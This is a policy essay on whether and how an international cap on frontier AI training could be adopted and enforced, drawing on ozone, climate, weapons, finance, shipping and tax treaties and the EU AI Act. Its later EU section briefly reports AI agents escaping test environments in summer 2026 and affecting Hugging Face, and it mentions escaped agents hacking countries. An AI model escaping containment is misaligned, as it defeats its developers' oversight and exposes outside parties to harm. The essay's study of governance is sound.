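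Violations of the CFC ban were also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Detecting the violation took about five years but did not require entering a factory. Air monitoring could not detect an AI training run in the same way, because training emits no distinctive gas.

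An AI treaty could copy parts of the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues' draft already reserves chips for parties, which resembles the protocol's ban on CFC trade with non-parties, and access to existing models could serve the same purpose as the protocol's fund. But the trade ban worked because the main producers had joined the treaty, and without the United States, the parties to an AI treaty would have few chips to withhold.

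### Why the climate treaty did not

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for rich countries but did not restrict trade with countries that did not join. Fossil fuels, the main source of those emissions, were also much harder to replace, because they supplied most of the world's energy and no company had a full substitute ready to sell.

That summer the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, one of whose sponsors represented the coal state of West Virginia. People mostly remember the resolution for demanding limits on developing countries, but it also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. A compute cap that bound China would meet the first condition but could easily fail the second.

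A country may abandon a limit that its main competitor has not accepted, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002, after President Bush had rejected it, and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level, partly because Alberta's oil sands were expanding. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion, mostly on other countries' emission credits. The withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of the period in which Canada's emissions counted, and the country faced almost no penalty.

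Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) offers a blunter explanation, that the United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol on ozone and lose from the Kyoto Protocol on climate. On the estimates Sunstein collected, Montreal would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, while Kyoto would bring $12 billion in benefits at a cost of $325 billion. The benefits of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if the United States had acted alone. Economists now put the damage from climate change much higher, but senators voted in 1997 based on what they believed then.

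Estimates of a compute cap's value would vary even more. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so they consider a cap worth almost any sacrifice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS that there is zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). On his estimate, a cap looks like a worse deal than the Kyoto Protocol.

### Two weapons treaties and two industries

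Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit private factories, and the American chemical industry helped make that possible. Companies lent their plants for trial inspections in the late 1980s, while the treaty was still being negotiated. In 1989 officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. Industry advice shaped the rules on confidential information and on "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

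Vaynman and Volpe stress that chemical companies wanted limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to protect their trade secrets. The companies got many of those limits and then lobbied for the treaty. The convention also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined, and American manufacturers said they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

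Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Drug companies had long complained about the risk to business information.

The drug companies were only partly to blame. The Bush administration disliked several treaties that year, and inspectors might have asked awkward questions about its secret work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb as part of its defensive research. Many arms-control experts also doubted that any inspection could reliably catch a weapons programme that needed so little equipment.

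Inspections also put drug companies' trade secrets at greater risk than chemical companies'. An inspector can test a chemical plant for nerve-agent ingredients without learning much about how it makes paint, but a drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe, and anyone who takes a sample can grow more of it.

AI resembles biology in this respect, because someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole model. But it resembles the chemical industry in scale, so AI companies might accept inspectors who only count chips long before they accept inspectors who can see weights or training code.

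A bigger weakness of the chemical weapons precedent is that chemical companies did not sell nerve gas, so the convention required only paperwork, inspections and limits on a few sales. A compute cap would forbid the product that the leading AI companies most want to make. Even DuPont gave up only a small part of its business when it stopped making CFCs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides AI.

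### Where the AI companies stood in 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked the UN Security Council for international rules in September. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and a system for reporting serious incidents. None of these measures would limit the size of a training run.

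Amodei's essay from earlier that month proposes three steps. The first is the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised, who would work much like the supervisors inside some banks. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. He concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In the third and last step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones through a treaty.

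In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November, proposing a law with audits, risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants American states to be free to pass stricter laws and supports three bills on chip controls.

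Other support for pacing was more limited. Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding capabilities back would not satisfy a compute cap, because a company breaks the cap during training even if it never releases the model.

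Nvidia and Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown outright. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "We don't need any new laws" at Dreamforce, a software conference where Dario Amodei had spoken earlier (Stanciuc (2026), *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* quotes him as wanting to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he also said that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. His position seems to have hardened quickly, since Dina notes that in August he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. He later challenged Amodei's warnings in person at the White House (Stan (2026), *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*).

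Huang's position fits his business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every competitor, so it profits from the race whoever wins.

Mark Zuckerberg argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He added that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and he backed independent evaluators (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety, and Zuckerberg wrote that it had not called for everyone else to do the same first.

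Liability works reasonably well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, or for victims abroad who would have to sue in an American court. Amodei wants to keep liability law as it is, but thinks it is not enough without regulation.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Zuckerberg also denies that competition forces a lab to hurry, but he concludes that labs can be trusted to slow down on their own, while Bengio thinks governments should stop accepting excuses and write binding rules.

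### When companies want their rivals bound

Commercial interests can make limits harder or easier to adopt. Companies lobby against limits that would lose them money, but DuPont and chemical exporters lobbied for treaties when the alternative was worse for them. A government finds it much easier to ratify a treaty that its own industry wants. The better record of trade and finance treaties is consistent with this, though companies profit from those treaties directly.

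A company that expects limits at home can try to extend them to its competitors or try to get rid of them. The cases suggest that this choice depends on whether the limits can reach those competitors. DuPont could try to extend them because its main competitors were in allied countries and the treaty's trade rules could reach almost everyone. Canadian oil producers had no way to bind their American competitors, so they had an interest in escaping the limits.

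Anthropic somewhat resembles DuPont. It has accepted outside evaluators and wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had also called for binding audits earlier in the year. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so it may benefit from a slower one. This does not make Amodei insincere. The ozone layer is recovering even though DuPont also stood to profit from the ozone treaty.

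Meta's position is harder to explain in these terms. A company that trails the leaders should gain from a rule that holds them back, but Zuckerberg opposes coordination, perhaps because he expects the leaders to write the rules.

The theory also works less well for China. Anthropic argues in a paper about 2028 that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, and that their large lead in computing power makes this possible. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. So the company mainly plans to keep its Chinese competitors behind, and a shared limit is a secondary, more distant goal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, which called pacing an attempt to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". DuPont's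 European competitors also distrusted American motives, but their governments were not preparing for a possible war with the United States.

Industry support for a limit may not be enough to persuade even the companies' own government. The United States fought a carbon price on shipping that much of the shipping industry wanted, and Trump refused to slow AI after the heads of the leading labs had asked for a slowdown. Companies can probably block a treaty more easily than they can secure one.

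### Does AI have a substitute?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. A refrigerator needs a fluid that boils at the right temperature. CFCs damaged the ozone layer because of the chlorine they carried into the upper atmosphere, so chemists could remove the chlorine and still make a fluid with a suitable boiling point.

A frontier model's usefulness is harder to separate from its danger. The skill that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, and a model that can run a company's software project for a week can also do a lot of harm in that time. Specialised systems could replace some of what a general model does with less risk. For example, a model that only predicts protein shapes cannot carry out a cyberattack on a hospital. But customers pay for general models because they don't want a separate system for every task, and an army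 would not accept a protein model as a substitute for a general one.

Amodei would answer that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". On this view, the substitute for a carelessly built model is a carefully built one of the same size, and a compute cap would ban both. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence carefully enough, so the substitute doesn't exist. They disagree mostly about how hard the technical problem is, which a treaty's drafters can't settle.

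The CFC case gives some reason to think that limiting a technology can lead companies to develop a substitute. DuPont cut back its search for CFC replacements around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and revived it in 1986. A cap on AI development might similarly lead companies to spend more on making models safer, as long as they believed that governments would relax the cap for a model that passed a safety test.

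Companies could also replace the lost revenue without developing a substitute technology. Zuckerberg wants labs to use most of their computing power for "serving people" instead of racing to build systems that improve themselves. A lab under a cap could do that with its existing models, and Nvidia could sell it the chips, perhaps including the security hardware that Aarne and Petrie propose for checking compliance. This would not make up for the growth that investors expect, but it would give the companies a business that the treaty allows and that they would want to protect.

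Some of the first replacements for CFCs, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase them down as well. American manufacturers had the next generation of coolants ready and lobbied for the amendment, which the Senate approved by 69 to 27 in 2022. The substitutes for large training runs could become a problem much sooner. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a small legal model could match today's forbidden ones before the parties to an AI agreement had finished negotiating an amendment to cover it.

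## Pressure between states: enforcing a limit and blocking one

When a government rejects a limit because its companies oppose it, other governments can penalize the rejection, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. For AI, the possible tools range from publishing a list of badly regulated countries to bombing a data centre. Opponents of a limit can apply pressure too. Since 2025 the United States has used threats of tariffs and taxes to help delay one international agreement and to win an exemption from another.

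### Certification and listing

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December, sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI. He would start with a standards body that certifies national regulation. Governments could set it up within months through a summit declaration. The body would name the countries that fall short and ask its members to trade AI technology only with certified ones. Its standards could, for example, ban developing models that pose serious biological risks, or allow AI to build its own successors only under strict oversight.

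*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an earlier version of the plan. After some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws restricted trade with uncertified countries. Sanctions often fail because each government would rather leave the expense to the others. Under this rule, governments would instead have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the standards.

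Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has 40 members, about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards, and it never inspects a bank. It puts countries on its "grey list" roughly as follows:

1. Assessors from other countries review a country's laws and how well they work in practice.
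2. A country with poor results usually gets a year to fix the main problems.
3. If it makes too little progress, it agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the Task Force publishes its name.
4. The Task Force reviews progress at its regular meetings, and removes the country after a visit confirms the reforms.

A separate black list covers the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with those countries.

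Private banks do most of the damage to listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks charge customers in listed countries more or stop serving them. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The list has also pushed fairly large economies to reform. Turkey, a G20 member, spent almost three years on it and was removed in 2024 after making reforms.

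The Task Force has had much less success with great powers. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Its decisions need consensus, and its members include China and India. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but it did not put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, though American campaigners had also wanted one for years. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from that law, apparently without much fear of the consequences.

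The Task Force could hardly punish the United States as it punished Turkey, because banks obey the list largely out of fear of losing access to dollars. An AI list would have a similar weakness, since the best chips and models are mostly American. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, but gives no source.

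In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who worked on the Task Force's standards, argues that finance is a better analogy for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. She is right that private companies own the technology, but an AI company under a strict cap would lose the next version of its main product, whereas a bank can turn away money launderers and keep its main business.

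Trager expects the United States and China to join the body he proposes, especially if their trading partners do. This is plausible if the body sets standards like incident reporting and outside audits, which the leading American companies have already partly accepted, but much less plausible if it imposes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Conditional market access

Governments can also bar a company from selling its models until it meets their conditions. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed this for middle powers in October, in an essay that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa would join the EU's members in demanding independent audits and testing before deployment. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a safety agenda before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. By October, more than 30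 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control, up from the original 22.

Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if their regulator falls short, and China and the EU have related rules. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until their government fixed the problems, which took more than two years.

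A company will accept a condition on market access if the market is worth more to it than the condition costs. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year in the coalition's countries (the figures are invented). It will pay $200 million a year for tests and audits to keep that income, but it will leave if the coalition tells it to give up a new generation of models that would earn $40 billion a year elsewhere. Market access is therefore a good tool for getting safety tests but a poor one for getting a deep cap.

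The company's departure would also hurt the coalition, whose hospitals, banks and programmers use the models. These users may also lose access for reasons they can't control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone.

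Trager and colleagues suggested a broader ban on importing any goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. It would put much more trade at stake, but customs officers would struggle to apply it because a car designed with an uncertified model, for example, looks like any other car.

Other writers doubt that middle powers should attempt so much. Brookings argues that their collective effort "should remain modest" and aim to preserve choice and bargaining power. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks that AI safety advocates should help these countries pursue their national interests instead of global governance. The two aims conflict less than Leicht suggests if a country's interest is to avoid being hacked by an escaped AI agent. But a government that must choose between a safety campaign and access to the best models will probably choose the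 models.

### Withholding chips

A few countries provide essential supplies for building frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Trager also lists South Korean memory and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. All of these governments could refuse to export to countries that fail the standards.

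Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a plan to use this bottleneck for a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits. The old chips would gradually go out of use. The researchers who proposed the plan think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Companies could keep selling AI services in the meantime, which makes the plan less expensive than cutting off chips.

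Export controls have slowed China but not stopped it. Within a year of the American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing the kind of chip they were meant to block, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Export controls also don't affect the chips a country already has, so cutting off chip exports to the United States would limit the growth of American data centres over several years but could not stop a training run starting next month.

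The suppliers would also take a big risk by cutting off the United States. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military support, and ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego. Forethought, a research group, proposes that allies keep supplying chips in exchange for continued access to American frontier models, rather than threatening to cut off supply. That trade would protect the allies from being left behind, but it would speed up frontier development.

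The United States already denies China the best chips and lithography machines, so other countries can't threaten to cut off much more. They could offer to lift the controls if China accepted a cap and inspections. That might be a strong inducement, though American officials would have to give up a policy they regard as one of their main advantages.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Scher and colleagues propose that states try diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans against a country working towards superintelligence before turning to the sabotage or bombing that their draft agreement allows. Parties would also promise not to impede one another's "reasonable measures" against development in countries outside the agreement.

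Sanctions have a mixed record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) rates about a third of 204 episodes as at least partly successful, and around half of those that sought only a modest change in policy. The political scientist Robert Pape had argued in 1997 that an earlier edition counted far too many successes, because it included cases where force or something else had decided the outcome. Sanctions look less likely to work when a government sees the demand as a matter of survival. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut much of their trade with it, but Russia kept fighting.

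The most severe threat is an attack on the project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states already deter one another in this way, and calls the condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the training run. They might begin with spying and covert hacking, move on to attacks on power supplies, and end by bombing the data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making such a bid. The paper recommends that states make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

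A cap could help such deterrence by giving states a clear line to defend. It would also expose the main weakness of deterrence, since an attacker has to find a project in time to stop it. A gigawatt data centre is easy to see from space, but the 260 chips that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months would fit in an ordinary building. Once the model was finished, a copy of its weights stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of that building.

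Past attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before.

States have been much more careful with great powers. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask Moscow about stopping China's nuclear programme, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. American officials considered a strike again in 1964 and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb that October. If two superpowers would not attack China before it had nuclear weapons, a threat to bomb Chinese or American data centres today is hard to believe. Forethought discusses an arrangement that would let allies destroy US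 data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI, but sees it as a step for much later, once the world understands how strategically important advanced AI is.

### How the shipping plan stalled

Blocking a rule is easier than enforcing one, as the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have found. In April 2025 they voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. It would have held ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tons to a fuel standard that tightened over time, and charged them for emissions above the permitted level. It would have been the first global carbon price on any industry, and much of the shipping industry wanted it.

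Governments met in London that October to adopt the plan, which most people expected to be a formality. The United States had threatened tariffs and port taxes before the meeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the United States aimed its threats of tariffs and sanctions especially at developing countries, whose delegates called the pressure "bullying" and "unprecedented". The day before the vote, President Trump wrote that the United States would not stand for a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and would not comply with it in any form.

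On Friday 17 October, Singapore proposed delaying the decision by a year, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* reports 57 votes for the delay, 49 against and 21 abstentions.

The voting rules helped the opponents. Adopting the plan required two-thirds of the treaty parties present and voting, but postponing it required only a simple majority. An adopted plan could still have failed if states with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage had objected in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have small economies but together register over 40% of that tonnage, which makes them obvious targets for pressure from anyone who wants to stop a shipping rule. Liberia opposed the plan before the vote.

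American threats were only one cause of the delay. Saudi Arabia and Russia had their own reasons to object, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which all have big fleets, threatened to break with the rest of the EU. Some of the 57 states that voted for the delay may have done so because they thought a narrow win would be worthless. *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025), the UN's account, mentions American objections that the plan could raise shipping costs by more than 10%.

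Governments extended the delay in 2026. In May they kept the plan as the basis for negotiation but agreed to keep discussing alternatives, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026). Five days of talks in late November, with nearly 1,400 registered participants, failed to settle the remaining disputes. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the IMO then used the day reserved for a possible vote to extend its ordinary meeting. That meeting ended on 4 December without a decision.

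Talks will resume in April 2027. Any carbon price would start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would not have to comply before 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an alternative fuel. According to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*, most countries reportedly still support the original plan, and wars and disrupted oil supplies have pushed energy security up their agendas. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice (WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

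Washington only needed enough governments to prefer waiting, even if they didn't support its own scheme. An AI cap would be even more vulnerable to this tactic. A two-year delay is merely frustrating in shipping, but in AI it would let developers train several more generations of models.

### The minimum tax and autonomous weapons

The United States has also escaped a rule that others had designed to reach countries that stayed out. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. If a company's home government taxed its profits too lightly, other countries where it did business could collect the difference. A government that refused to take part would therefore lose that revenue to other governments. This is the same idea as Trager and colleagues' trade rule, but in theory it is stronger because each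 government gains revenue by enforcing it.

It failed against the United States anyway. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that the deal had no force there. Republicans in Congress then drafted a provision, the "revenge tax", that would have raised American taxes on investors from countries that applied the rule. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the system, and Congress dropped the provision. In January 2026 the wider group of nearly 150 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption. The agreement survived, and American companies still pay the minimum taxes that other countries impose on profits earned within their borders, but its main parts do not apply to groups from the country where many of the biggest companies are based.

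An AI agreement could easily end the same way. Members might keep their rules for one another but exempt American developers to avoid a trade war. That exemption would be tolerable for a tax, which would still raise money from everyone else, but it would leave most of the world's frontier training outside a cap.

Consensus rules give opponents a still easier way to block a treaty, because they don't need to threaten anyone. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, under a UN weapons convention since 2014 but have not produced a treaty. Decisions there need consensus, and in 2022 Russia kept a meeting from formally opening by objecting to its agenda. Most states have turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The United States voted for a resolution on the subject in 2023, but it joined Russia in voting against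 further work towards an agreement in November 2025, when an Assembly committee backed that work by 156 votes to 5. The majority could negotiate its own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but it would not bind the states furthest ahead with the weapons.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than any other group of states in binding frontier developers. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries and covers any company that offers its models there, wherever the company trained them. The Act makes market access conditional on compliance through ordinary law, so it does not require US agreement.

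The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, document their safety tests, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It does not cap training. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A leading AI company could afford the maximum fine, which is $300 million for each $10 billion in sales, so the power to remove a model from the market is the larger threat.

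The escapes of summer 2026 were the Commission's first big test. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or perhaps January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

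The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. No court has decided how the exemption and Article 55 apply together.

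The dispute matters for a future cap because a cap would restrict the stage that the exemption covers. Even on the official's broad reading, a company could train a model of any size without breaking the Act, as long as the model stayed contained. If judges give more weight to Article 55, the Commission could supervise some development before release, but it still could not forbid a training run because of its size.

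The EU's own member states have weakened other parts of the law. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, and the Commission refused to "stop the clock" the following month. In November, France and Germany asked for a year's delay to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and the Commission proposed a delay of its own the next day. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the change took effect in late July 2026. It delayed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 because the technical standards were not ready, but left the rules for general-purpose models intact. Most European companies use AI without building frontier models, so the rules left intact were probably the ones that burdened them least.

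American pressure has not removed those rules either. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital regulations hurt American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States over a separate EU law on online content. Bloomberg notes that the planned investigations could raise tensions further. The Commission has so far asked questions but imposed no penalty on either company under the AI Act, so Washington has had little to retaliate against. An order to withdraw a leading American model would show much more clearly whether the EU can withstand American pressure.

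### When many states can move a leading one

The United States does sometimes give way, as it did over its steel tariffs in 2003 when the EU was ready to retaliate. China also got it to give way in October 2025 by using export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. After China announced broad new controls, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but three weeks later the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States cut an existing tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to more Chinese companies.

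China had something American industry could not quickly replace, could survive the retaliation, and needed only its own government to decide. The shipping plan's supporters had more votes but none of these advantages. The small countries among them each faced American tariffs alone, and the United States would have lost little even if they had all stayed angry.

Pressure is also more likely to work when the demand is small. A president can present dropping a tariff as a deal, but giving up frontier AI development is a much larger concession, at least for a president who believes that whoever gets superintelligence first wins. Outside testing and incident reports are smaller demands, so other countries have a decent chance of getting them from American companies, especially if they pressure the companies directly and ask nothing of Washington. The EU is trying this now, and Anthropic and OpenAI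 have signed its code of practice.

If other governments tried to force a cap on the United States, they would have a better chance of succeeding by withholding chip supplies than by voting. Passing a rule takes many governments, but a single supplier can hold up production if nobody else makes what it sells. Suppose five countries are each indispensable, and each has a 30% chance of resisting American threats. If they decide independently, the chance that all five resist is about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. In practice their decisions would depend heavily on one another, because a country acting alone would take all of the retaliation. The Dutch government would be unlikely to stop ASML's exports unless the EU had promised, before Washington made its first threat, to share the losses and retaliate in turn.
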